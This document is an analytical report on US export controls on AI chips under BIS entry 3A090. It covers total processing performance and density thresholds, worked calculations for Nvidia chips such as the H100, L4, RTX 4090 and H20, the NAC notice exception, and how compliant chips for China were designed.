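"Outside" means outside 3A090, though another entry or a restriction on the buyer may still apply. The literal wording of the second test for 3A090.b also covers some chips with a TPP above 4800. This makes no practical difference for data-centre chips, because BIS withholds the NAC licence exception from any that meet the tests of 3A090.a. A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4800, whatever its density.

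BIS didn't explain how it arrived at 5.92, but the number is just below the A100's density of 6.04. The second test for 3A090.a therefore covers chips that score as low as 1600, a third of the old limit of 4800, if they get about as much performance from each square millimetre as the A100 does.

### Five chips, step by step

**The A100** (2020) has a TPP of 4992, as calculated above. Nvidia gives its die area as 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. It falls under 3A090.a on both tests, exceeding the TPP threshold by only 4 per cent and the density threshold by only 2 per cent.

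The H100 (2022) performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second in its fastest version, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing that by its die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.45, more than three times the density threshold. The slower plug-in card has a TPP of about 12,100 and a density of about 14.9. Both versions far exceed the thresholds in 3A090.a.

**The L40S** has a TPP of 733 × 8 = 5864. The hardware site ServeTheHome gives the die area as 608.44 square millimetres, so the density is 9.64 and the card falls under 3A090.a on both tests. The 2022 entry would not have covered it, even without a special version for China, because it has no NVLink and its only connection carries 64 GB/s, about a tenth of the old bandwidth limit.

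The older L40 falls in the middle tier, 3A090.b. It has the same number of cores and the same area as the L40S, but Cisco lists only 362 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2896 and a density of 4.76. An exporter who mistakenly used the sparse speed would get a TPP of 5792 and put the chip in 3A090.a. The L40 was not among the products for which the government brought the licence requirement forward in October 2023, because that order covered data-centre products with a TPP of at least 4800.

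**The L4** (2023) is a small 72-watt card that Nvidia sells mainly for running trained models and processing video. Nvidia advertises 485 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 242.5 trillion without. The second figure gives a TPP of 1940, well under half of 4800. But the die measures only 294.5 square millimetres, so the density is 6.59, and the L4 falls under 3A090.a on the second test alone. Nvidia did not name the L4 in its October 2023 filing, but made clear that its list of affected products was incomplete.

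**The V100** (2017) performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2000. It uses non-planar transistors, so its whole die of 815 square millimetres counts, and its density is 2.45. A chip with a TPP between 1600 and 2400 needs a density of at least 3.2 to fall under even 3A090.b, so the V100 is outside the entry.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
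|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| H100 (fastest version) | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | 3A090 | 3A090.a |
| L40S | 5864 | 608 | 9.64 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| L40 | 2896 | 608 | 4.76 | Outside | 3A090.b |
| L4 | 1940 | 294.5 | 6.59 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| V100 | 2000 | 815 | 2.45 | Outside | Outside |

In the last two rows, BIS put the L4 in the same category as the H100 but did not control the V100, even though the V100 has a slightly higher TPP than the L4, three times the memory bandwidth and much faster links to other chips. CSET suggests that officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1600, but a limit that low would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density is a rough measure of how modern a chip is, and the exclusion for chips outside data centres exempts most gaming cards. *How Much Progress Has There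 Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 102 Nvidia data-centre chips and found that none released before 2019 falls under the controls, while most of those released since 2020 do.

### One large chip or many small ones

To see how density blocks the purchase of many small chips in place of a large one, suppose that 4800 were the only limit. A manufacturer could divide the H100's design into four smaller chips, each with a quarter of the circuits:

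15,832 ÷ 4 = 3958 TPP, on 814 ÷ 4 = 203.5 square millimetres

If an H100 were divided into four equal chips, each would have a TPP below 4800. If TPP were the only test, a Chinese company could buy all four and have the same peak performance as one H100. But dividing a chip doesn't change its performance density, because performance and area shrink in proportion. Each quarter still has a density of 19.45 and falls under 3A090.a.

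The density test doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1600. If the manufacturer divides the H100 into ten, each piece has a TPP of about 1583 and is outside 3A090 at any density. The importer would have to receive the pieces separately, because two of them on one board would add up to 3166 and fall under 3A090.a again. The rule leaves this workaround possible but makes it more expensive, because each piece would need its own memory, packaging and connections, and a model spread over ten chips requires more communication than a model on one.

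The extra expense comes from electricity, as existing chips show. About eight L4s or eight V100s match the peak performance of one H100. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, while eight L4s draw 576 and eight V100s draw 2,400. Under the 2022 rule, a Chinese company could have bought any number of L4s and, on paper, matched the H100's performance with less electricity, although the L4's slow connections make it a poor choice for training large models. 3A090 still doesn't cover the V100, but eight V100s need more than three times as much power as one H100. The density test therefore does most to stop the most efficient substitutions.

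The rule also does not limit the total performance of a group of chips. One commenter asked how the AI chip limit relates to an older control on computers, based on a measure called adjusted peak performance. BIS answered that the older measure describes the combined performance of many chips, whereas 3A090 concerns a single chip. A company can therefore keep adding chips just below the thresholds for as long as it can pay for and power them.

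The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that per-chip measures have limited strategic relevance where buyers can network different chips in similar ways, and that performance per dollar is what matters for a cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, for example, Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computing performance but also cost a third as much, so buyers got the same performance per dollar.

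This is a good argument about what to worry about, but it's hard to turn into a legal threshold. Prices change with demand, differ between customers and are easy to manipulate, while a chip's speed and area are fixed once it is made. Density is loosely connected with cost, since silicon from an advanced factory is expensive, but the price of a card also includes memory, packaging and the manufacturer's profit.

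### Lower density through more silicon

Density has a weakness as a measure because a designer can reduce it by making the chip larger or by switching off part of the chip. Unused circuits still count towards the area.

Nvidia did this with the L20, a card for the Chinese market. CSET's *A Growing Yard* lists it among the products that chipmakers created by disabling parts of existing designs. The L20 uses the same 608-square-millimetre die as the L40S but performs only about 239 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is about 1912, and its density is 3.14, just below the 3.2 at which 3A090.b would begin. The L4 has almost the same performance, but it needs a licence for China and the L20 doesn't, because the L20 spreads that performance over twice as much silicon.

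The test worked in one sense, because Nvidia had to use a die that could have reached a TPP of 5864 for a product with a third of that, and the buyer got a less efficient card. But the L20 has twice the L4's memory and almost three times its memory bandwidth, so a company that wants to run a large language model would probably prefer the L20 even if both were freely available.

A chip with a TPP just below 2400 needs more than 750 square millimetres of logic to keep its density below 3.2. This is possible on one die, since the A100, H100 and V100 are all larger, and the H20 is close to both limits. A chip with a TPP just below 4800 has to keep its density below 1.6, which takes 3,000 square millimetres, or nearly four A100 dies. The highest TPP a single large die can have outside the entry is therefore about half the old limit.

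A designer can fill the additional area with cache, which is memory that sits right next to the processing units. Cache counts towards the chip's area, so it lowers the density, and it also makes the chip better at some tasks. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched systematically for designs that comply with the limits and compared them with a chip that the controls restrict. The best compliant designs were 4 per cent faster than the restricted chip in prefill, when a language model processes the whole prompt at once, and 27 per cent faster in decoding, when it produces the answer one token at a time.

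### Memory

Decoding gained more because it depends mainly on memory, which neither TPP nor density measures. For each new token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it performs very few calculations on each weight.

A model with 40 billion weights of 8 bits each occupies 40 GB. The L40S reads 864 GB per second, so it needs about 46 milliseconds to read the weights once. The calculation takes two operations per weight, or 80 billion in all, which the card can do in about 0.1 milliseconds at 733 trillion operations per second. The processing units that determine the card's TPP are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

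The 80 GB A100 reads about 1,900 GB per second from memory and needs about 21 milliseconds per token. For a single user, it produces around 48 tokens per second, compared with 22 on the L40S, even though the L40S has the higher TPP.

A company with many users can use the chip more efficiently by processing their requests together, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. In this example, the L40S would have to process more than 400 requests at a time before calculation became the bottleneck. This estimate ignores the memory that each user's conversation takes up, which often limits the chip to fewer requests. TPP therefore matters for a busy service, as well as for prefill and training, where the chip works on many tokens at once. That fits BIS's stated purpose for the 2023 rule, which was to control chips for training advanced models.

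The distinction between training and running a model has since become less useful. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says the controls date from a time when running models was a small part of developing them. Models now generate many of their own training examples and reason at length before answering, and both are decoding. According to Epoch AI, memory bandwidth is especially important when the input or output is long.

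The mismatch may grow if manufacturers build chips specifically for this work. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that every mainstream AI chip has far more computing power than decoding needs and too little memory to hold a modern model. A chip that corrected this would produce text more efficiently and have a lower TPP than today's chips, so it might not need a licence.

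BIS could measure more than one property. Ning and Wentzlaff found that chips with the same theoretical computing speed can differ widely in how fast they run a model. When they added details of the chip's design to the measure, the spread became up to 42.4 times narrower. They also propose using such details to distinguish data-centre chips from gaming chips, so that the distinction no longer depends on marketing. However, additional measures would make the rule more complex. Companies had complained over the previous year that they couldn't reliably calculate even one number, and each added measure gives designers another boundary to work around.

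BIS later added high-bandwidth memory to the entry as 3A090.c. This fast, stacked memory sits next to the processor in the most powerful AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the paragraph covers memory with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, unless it is already in the same package as a processor. The control makes it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but an American chip with a low TPP and a lot of fast memory remained outside 3A090.

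### Fixed limits and faster chips

The rule's thresholds, such as 4800 TPP, are fixed, while chips improve quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chip becomes about eleven times as fast in five years. By their calculation, the fastest chip available in the United States in 2025, Nvidia's B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the best Nvidia chip that the thresholds allowed into China without a licence. They say the best chips had already passed the permitted level in 2020.

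The widening gap suits the aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, but the figure of 23.6 depends on the controls working and on nobody else selling comparable chips. It also compares only TPP. Memory size and bandwidth have improved much more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so the two chips probably differ a good deal less in how fast they produce text.

How far a chip exceeds the rule's thresholds also depends on which threshold is used. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, puts the H200 at nine times the maximum that the thresholds permit. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its TPP is 3.3 times 4800 but 9.9 times 1600. CFR evidently used the 1600 limit, which only matters for chips with a high enough density. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* probably uses the same limit when it reports that the B30A,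 a chip Nvidia was reportedly planning for China, would exceed the thresholds more than 18 times. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who assumes a limit of 4800 will overestimate both chips' performance about threefold.

As chips improve, the fixed limits also begin to cover products that BIS probably never intended to cover. BIS anticipated this for chips outside data centres, and wrote that it had excluded those below 4800 so that the entry would not cover more and more of them over time. It did not make a similar exclusion for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every server.

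CPU designers have started adding circuits that multiply matrices, because sending data to a separate AI chip causes delays and makes programming harder. In an analysis of more than 900 products, CSET found 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors in the tier eligible for the NAC exception. Three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 chip may need a full licence for export to China. CSET doubts that BIS intended this, since BIS named CPUs in the less restrictive entry 3A991 and left them off the list of examples in 3A090.

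CPU makers rarely publish a speed in operations per second, so exporters have to calculate it from the number of cores, the operations each core performs per clock cycle and the number of cycles per second. Most server processors have a guaranteed base clock and a faster boost clock, and BIS had not specified which to use. Suppose a processor has 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimetres of silicon:

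| | Base clock, 1.9 billion cycles per second | Boost clock, 2.9 billion cycles per second |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations per second | 249 | 380 |
| TPP | 1992 | 3041 |
| Density | 1.33 | 2.03 |
| Result | Outside | 3A090.b |

CSET used the boost clock where it could, because the technical notes call for the highest theoretically possible speed. The result is an upper limit that the processor will rarely reach, since it assumes perfect cooling, no waiting for memory and no calculation that depends on the result of another.

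BIS could exempt CPUs, but Chinese companies might then use them to run models and free their scarce AI chips for training. If BIS keeps CPUs in the entry, Intel and its competitors can probably disable the new circuits and keep selling the processors. CSET is more concerned that Chinese customers will expect further restrictions and switch to domestic processors early. Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China, so it could lose much more from such a switch than from controls on the 13 processors.

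## Gaming cards and the advance-notice requirement: the RTX 4090

Graphics cards for video games do much the same arithmetic as AI chips, and the fastest of them in October 2023, Nvidia's RTX 4090, exceeded the new performance limit. BIS had created the licence exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) partly for such cards, so the rule was not legally a ban, despite the title of HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports*. But BIS attached conditions that make the exception almost useless for selling cards to gamers.

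### Why a gaming card crossed the limit

The RTX 4090 uses the same die as the L40S, the data-centre card with a TPP of 5864. Nvidia switches on 16,384 of the processing cores in the RTX 4090 and 18,176 in the L40S, and rates both at about the same clock speed. The L40S performs 733 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so the gaming card should manage about 733 × 16,384 ÷ 18,176 = 661 trillion. Nvidia's specifications agree: they give 1,321 trillion with sparsity, which is twice as much. The TPP is therefore

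660.6 × 8 ≈ 5285

The RTX 4090's TPP of 5285 is 10 per cent above the limit of 4800. Its density is 5285 ÷ 608.44 = 8.69, but density does not matter at this TPP.

The RTX 4090's TPP score overstates how useful the card is for training. Training software usually multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps the running totals in 32-bit numbers. Nvidia halves the RTX 4090's speed in that mode, to about 165 trillion operations per second, while the L40S reaches 362 trillion. At that speed the RTX 4090 would score about 2640, but the TPP formula doesn't account for the bit length of the running total.

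Most gaming cards are exempt from 3A090 under Note 2, which excludes chips that have a TPP below 4800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. The RTX 4090 does not qualify because its TPP is 4800 or more.

Note 2 makes a large difference to cheaper cards. Nvidia's RTX 4070, which launched at $599 in 2023, uses the same die as the L4. It has a TPP of about 1865 and a density of about 6.33, so without the note it would fall under 3A090.a, as the L4 does.

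### Which chips need a notice

Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* explains that NAC is available for chips in the lower tier, 3A090.b, even if their makers sell them for data centres. Chips in 3A090.a qualify only if they are not designed or marketed for data centres. The result in November 2023 for the chips discussed so far was as follows.

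| Chip | TPP | Density | Data-centre product | Place in the rule | Needed for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 5864 | 9.64 | Yes | 3A090.a | Licence |
| L4 | 1940 | 6.59 | Yes | 3A090.a | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5285 | 8.69 | No | 3A090.a | Notice under NAC |
| L40 | 2896 | 4.76 | Yes | 3A090.b | Notice under NAC |
| RTX 4070 | 1865 | 6.33 | No | Outside | Neither |
| V100 | 2000 | 2.45 | Yes | Outside | Neither |

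The advance-notice requirement applies only to chips that 3A090 covers. The RTX 4090 needs a notice because its total processing performance is above 4800. The L40 is below the strictest tier but still on the control list, while the V100 is below both tiers and needs no notice. Summaries of the rule often misstate which chips are eligible. Export Compliance Daily's *Census Issues AES Codes for Exports Under BIS License Exception NAC* (2024) describes them as falling "just below" the control parameters, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* also places them just below the restricted threshold.

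The exception also covers computers and other products that contain an eligible chip, so a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 needs a notice too. Products with controlled encryption must also meet the terms of a separate encryption exception.

### From purchase order to confirmation number

An American company that wants to sell 200 RTX 4090s to an animation studio in Shanghai first needs a written purchase order from the studio. Commercial samples don't require a purchase order, but a sample going to China still requires a notice.

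The exporter must file the notice through BIS's online licensing system at least 25 calendar days before shipping. BIS listed the required contents on 29 December 2023 in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023). The exporter has to identify the card, everyone involved in the sale and the expected use, and state the quantity, value, TPP and performance density. It also has to attach a data sheet or similar document showing how the manufacturer designed and marketed the card. An exporter who doesn't know the performance density can authorise BIS to ask the manufacturer.

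BIS then reviews the notice with the other agencies that handle export controls. It may tell the company within the 25 days that the sale needs a licence. Otherwise, BIS answers through its tracking system on the 25th day. The company either receives a confirmation number, which it enters in its export filing, or learns that it cannot use the exception and must apply for a licence. It can't complete the filing without the number, so it can't treat a lack of reply as permission.

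BIS may turn down a sale even if the chip is eligible. When an exporter asked whether the 25 days served only to check the technical parameters, BIS replied that it also considers the quantity, the buyer and the use. For the same reason, it declined to publish a list of eligible chips. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) objected that companies would find it hard to plan without one. It is reasonable for BIS to treat 10 cards for a studio differently from 10,000 for an unknown data centre, but it could have listed the eligible chips without promising to approve any particular sale.

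The NAC exception does not override the separate restrictions on particular buyers and uses, so a company on the Entity List cannot receive an RTX 4090 under it. In the 2023 rule, BIS also barred using the exception for military purposes or military buyers.

The greatest obstacle for a gaming card is in the filing instructions, under which each notice can name only one final recipient and one end user, and "a distributor may not be a party". Gaming cards usually pass from the manufacturer to a distributor, then to a shop, and finally to a customer whose name the manufacturer never learns. The animation studio can meet these terms, but a shop selling to the public apparently can't. The exception that BIS introduced under the heading "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" therefore does little for ordinary customers and works best for organisations that buy in bulk, which are also the buyers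 most likely to use the cards for AI. Favouring these buyers makes some sense for security, because BIS can investigate a named organisation.

It is hard to tell how strict BIS has been with the sales that qualify, because neither its 2023 answers nor its later filing guidance, *License exceptions*, gives the number of notices exporters have filed or BIS has refused.

### Where exporters can skip the notice

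In the 2023 rule, BIS required advance notice mainly for sales to China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters could use the license exception for the rest of groups D:1 and D:4 without notifying anyone. An American company could ship RTX 4090s to a Vietnamese games studio with only a purchase order, as long as no other restriction applied.

A transfer inside a country does not require a notice either. If the Shanghai studio later sells its cards to another Chinese company, the restrictions on particular buyers still apply, but BIS does not hear of the sale in advance. This weakens the review considerably, because BIS approves a sale based on one end user and one intended use.

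In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the exception, keeping the name NAC for sales that require a notice and moving the others into a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). It also wrote into the regulation that a sale requires a notice if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, wherever the buyer is located. A sale to the Vietnamese studio still requires no notice, but a sale to the Vietnamese subsidiary of a Chinese company does.

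Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* found that BIS described ACA inconsistently. The explanation at the front of BIS's rule allows transfers within a country to Chinese-owned companies without a notice, but the regulation doesn't clearly authorise such transfers outside China and the other embargoed countries. Only the regulation binds exporters, so a cautious company would not rely on the explanation.

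Other corrections made the exception easier to use. One notice can cover a series of shipments of the same product to the same end user, up to the stated total quantity and value. These totals can be estimates of future sales, but each shipment still needs its own purchase order. BIS also listed the events that stop the 25-day clock: a lapse in government funding, a catastrophe such as extreme weather, or a computer failure lasting several days.

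BIS also deleted the separate ban on military sales, calling it redundant because the exception is already subject to the general restrictions on buyers and uses. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 rule, in which BIS wrote that the ban covered more countries than the general military restrictions. If BIS was right in 2023, the deletion removed a safeguard in some countries. The deletion matters less in China, because BIS can still stop a military sale when it reviews the notice.

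Finally, BIS softened the consequences of a refusal. For chips eligible for NAC, which it called "less sensitive", it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review in the section of the regulations that contains the headquarters test. The presumption of denial still applied to data-centre chips in 3A090.a.

### The RTX 4090D

Nvidia had an alternative to filing notices, which was to make a slightly slower card. In late December 2023, the same week that BIS published its filing instructions, the company introduced the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market. It has 14,592 active cores instead of 16,384, at the same rated clock speed:

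5285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 4707

The RTX 4090D is 11 per cent slower than the RTX 4090 and 2 per cent below the TPP limit. Its density is 7.74, above the 5.92 at which a data-centre chip with the same TPP would fall under 3A090.a. But density does not count under Note 2, so Nvidia could sell the card through distributors and shops in China without a licence or a notice.

The two cards generate text for a single user almost equally fast, because both have 24 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1,008 GB/s. The missing cores matter more for training a model or serving many users at once.

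The same method required a larger performance cut in the next generation. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6700. The company rated the Chinese version, the RTX 5090D, at 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Half of that, multiplied by 4, gives a TPP of 4750, again just below the limit. The Chinese version's TPP was 11 per cent below the top card's in 2023 and 29 per cent below it in 2025. That gap will grow if gaming cards keep improving.

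### What "designed or marketed" leaves open

The rule distinguishes gaming chips from data-centre chips by how the maker designed and marketed them, so an RTX 4090 does not become a data-centre chip when a buyer puts it in a server. But a chip designed for gaming loses the exclusion if its maker advertises it for data centres. BIS asks exporters for documents showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip, but it has not said how much weight a single brochure or customer presentation would carry. Akin Gump noted that the April 2024 corrections did not clarify the phrase "designed or marketed" either.

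Nvidia separates its gaming cards from its data-centre cards partly by contract. Its licence for GeForce drivers, the software that runs the gaming cards, has for years prohibited most use in data centres. This supports the claim that Nvidia does not market the cards for data centres, but the licence cannot physically prevent anyone from installing them there.

The RTX 4090 and L40S show how little may separate the two categories. They share a die, neither has NVLink, and their TPPs differ by 10 per cent. The L40S has twice the memory and is much faster in the training mode described above. For a model that fits in 24 GB, however, the gaming card may generate text faster for a single user, because its memory bandwidth is 1,008 GB/s, compared with 864 GB/s for the L40S. In 2023, exports of the L40S to China faced a presumption of denial, while the RTX 4090 needed only a notice.

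Chinese buyers have used gaming cards for AI. Soon after the rule came out, photographs circulated of workshops removing the processors and memory from RTX 4090s and mounting them on new boards, with slimmer coolers so that several cards could fit in one server. Chinese sellers later offered versions with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount and the same as the L40S. Few gamers need that much, so the modified cards are good evidence of demand from AI users. This evidence isn't enough to determine how large that demand was, or whether anyone trained an important model on the cards.

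Abolishing Note 2, the obvious remedy, would put the $599 RTX 4070 in the same category as the H100. Even if BIS required only a notice instead of a licence, its rules on distributors and end users would probably end retail sales in China. A very large number of gamers would lose access to the cards in order to make a much smaller number of AI developers look elsewhere.

Those developers would lose something of value, but probably not their best means of training the largest models. About 3.4 RTX 4090Ds match the TPP of one H100, but together they draw about 1,430 watts at full power, compared with 700 for the H100, and they have no fast direct links. Note 2 reopens part of the route that the density test closed, since a company can buy as many of these cards as it likes. But the cards are less efficient than the L4s that BIS blocked, and they are better suited to running models and training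 smaller ones than to training at the frontier.

The exclusion seems reasonable for a rule about training, but its weakest part is its reliance on how chips are marketed. A test based on memory size, cooling or the speed of links between cards would be harder to satisfy by changing the marketing, though the 48 GB conversions suggest that workshops could undo some of these limits after export. In 2023 BIS was considering a wider exclusion and asked for comments on how to extend it to more chips that would raise no concerns about training large AI systems.

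### The exception in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since asked exporters for more information. In November 2024, *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* required only the TPP, the density and the marketing documents as technical evidence. By December 2025, BIS also wanted the memory bandwidth and a record of every approval for the same end user in the previous 12 months. If the chips were going into a computing cluster, the exporter had to state its total TPP and whether outsiders would use it, for instance through a cloud service.

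These questions fill gaps in the original notice. Previously, a buyer could have placed several moderate orders through different exporters, and each order would have looked harmless on its own. BIS can learn what the buyer is building from the cluster's total TPP, which it could not do from the score of a single card. It still relies on the exporter for the answers, and the exporter may know only what the buyer has said.

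Since January 2026, sellers of the RTX 4090 have had another possible route to China and Macau. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews licence applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The RTX 4090 is far below both limits. But the exporter must also meet conditions that BIS wrote with the much more powerful H200 in mind, such as testing by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to US customers. For a few hundred gaming cards, a notice under NAC, which the January rule left unchanged, remains much simpler.

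NAC was still in operation in the summer of 2026. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) told exporters to seek licences for Chinese-owned buyers unless one of a specified group of exceptions was available. NAC had been in that group since the 2023 rule. BIS's filing instructions for NAC were online in August.

The position after 19 November 2026 is less certain. On that day BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Diffusion Rule was a worldwide licensing scheme issued in January 2025. NAC is older, so the repeal would not end it automatically, but BIS had amended NAC in January 2025 and the repeal may have undone some of those changes. An exporter planning to send RTX 4090s to China in December 2026 would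 need to check the current regulation before relying on the exception or the longer list of questions.

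## The H20: a chip built to the new limits

Within weeks of the October 2023 rule, Nvidia had samples of three new data-centre chips for China that 3A090 did not cover: the H20, the L20 and the L2. The H20, which became the most important of the three, calculates at 15 per cent of the H100's speed, but it has more memory, reads that memory faster and has equally fast links to other chips. The US government began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025. By January 2026, the government was willing to consider licences for a chip with nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

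### Three chips, three limits

Nvidia built the H20 from the same die as the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists its speed as 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give the same TPP:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2368

Dividing the H20's TPP of 2368 by its die area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 2.91. The chip is far below the thresholds for the strict tier, 3A090.a, which requires a TPP of 4800 or a density of 5.92. It is much closer to the lower tier, 3A090.b. At its current density, it would enter that tier with a TPP of 2400, which is 32 more than it has. It would also enter at its current TPP if its density were 3.2, and its actual density is 9 per cent below that.

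The two smaller cards, the L20 and the L2, fall just below different limits. The L20 uses the same die as the L40S, and the L2 uses the same die as the L4. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* gives a TPP of 1912 for the L20 and 1544 for the L2.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Limit it stays under | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
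| H20 | 2368 | 814 | 2.91 | TPP of 2400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1912 | 608 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.8% |
| L2 | 1544 | 294.5 | 5.24 | TPP of 1600 | 3.5% |

The L2's density would put it in 3A090.b if its TPP were 1600 or more. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which published the specifications in 2023, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line". Density was also the limit that mattered for the L20. Its TPP is far below the 4800 threshold, which the hardware site Guru3D thought Nvidia had adjusted the chip to fit.

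The H20 has 78 active processing units and the H100 has 132, a cut of 41 per cent, but the H20's speed on 16-bit numbers is 85 per cent lower. Each remaining unit must therefore multiply matrices at only about a quarter of the H100's rate, so Nvidia did more than switch off units. TPP measures this kind of arithmetic, so Nvidia could cut it sharply and leave the rest of the chip largely unchanged.

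The H20 would also have been legal under the 2022 rule, despite its interconnect bandwidth of 900 GB/s, because its TPP is below 4800. Chinese customers had no reason to want such a chip while they could still buy the H800.

### Memory and links, which the limits ignored

Nvidia was generous with the properties that neither TPP nor density measures: memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of links to other chips.

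| | H100 (fastest version) | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2368 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 watts | 400 watts |

To comply with the 2022 rule, Nvidia had slowed NVLink on the A800 and H800 to 400 GB/s, less than half the H20's bandwidth. The H20 also has more memory than the H100, so a server with eight H20s holds 768 GB, compared with 640 GB for eight H100s. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, fits on the H20 server at 8 bits per parameter but not on the H100 server.

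Generating text for one user depends mainly on memory bandwidth, as the comparison of the L40S and the A100 showed. With a model of 70 billion 8-bit weights, which occupies 70 GB and fits on either chip, each token takes:

- H100: 70 ÷ 3,350 = 20.9 milliseconds, or about 48 tokens per second
- H20: 70 ÷ 4,000 = 17.5 milliseconds, or about 57 tokens per second

The calculation, 140 billion operations per token, takes even the H20 less than half a millisecond, so the H20 wins by 19 per cent.

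When a service processes many users' requests together, the comparison can go either way. Each additional user requires more calculation, and the chip also has to store a record of each conversation and reread it for every token. The figures in the next table are upper limits rather than predictions. They assume that the operator fills all the memory with conversations, splits the weights evenly between the chips and loses no time sending data between them.

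| Set-up | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, one user | 48 tokens per second | 57 tokens per second |
| One chip, 0.5 GB per conversation | 20 users, about 840 tokens per second | 52 users, about 2,110 tokens per second |
| Eight chips, 0.5 GB per conversation | 1,140 users, about 47,700 tokens per second | 1,396 users, about 16,900 tokens per second |
| Eight chips, 4 GB per conversation | 142 users, about 5,950 tokens per second | 174 users, about 7,250 tokens per second |

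A single H20 serves more than twice as many users as a single H100, because the model's weights leave so little memory free on the H100. With eight chips and short conversations, there is enough memory for over a thousand users, so calculation becomes the H20's bottleneck and the H100 is almost three times as fast. With long conversations, memory is the bottleneck again and the H20 outperforms the H100. Long conversations have become more common since 2023 because of models that reason at length before answering.

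The H20 is slow to process long prompts. A prompt of 10,000 tokens requires 1,400 trillion operations, which take the H100 about 0.7 seconds and the H20 about 4.7 seconds. A company with both chips can process prompts on the H100 and generate answers on the H20.

There are fewer measurements of the H20's performance than claims about it. SemiAnalysis wrote that one of Nvidia's three chips for China was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. It wrote this before the H20 went on sale, and 20 per cent is almost exactly the difference in memory bandwidth, so the figure looks like a calculation of the kind above. Wccftech reported that the H20 was 28 per cent slower than the top H100, apparently based on an entry in Geekbench 6, which is a general benchmark and a poor guide to performance on language models.

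Comparing the H200 with the H100 gives better evidence. The H200 calculates at the same speed but has 141 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, 1.4 times the H100's. In preliminary figures, Nvidia rated the H200 1.9 times as fast at running Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, and 1.6 times as fast at running GPT-3. Nvidia presumably chose flattering cases, but the two chips have the same TPP, so the whole gain comes from properties that the 2023 limits did not measure.

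Training speed, by contrast, usually depends on how fast a chip calculates, so the relevant ratio is 15,832 ÷ 2,368 = 6.7. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reported the same gap. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. Matching their peak speed would have required about 13,700 H20s, drawing nearly four times as much power. With only 2,048 H20s, training would have taken about a year. The H20's faster links would have made up some of the difference. Even so, the 2023 limits made it expensive to train advanced models in China, as BIS had designed them to, but did very little to restrict running those models.

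### The licence requirement of April 2025

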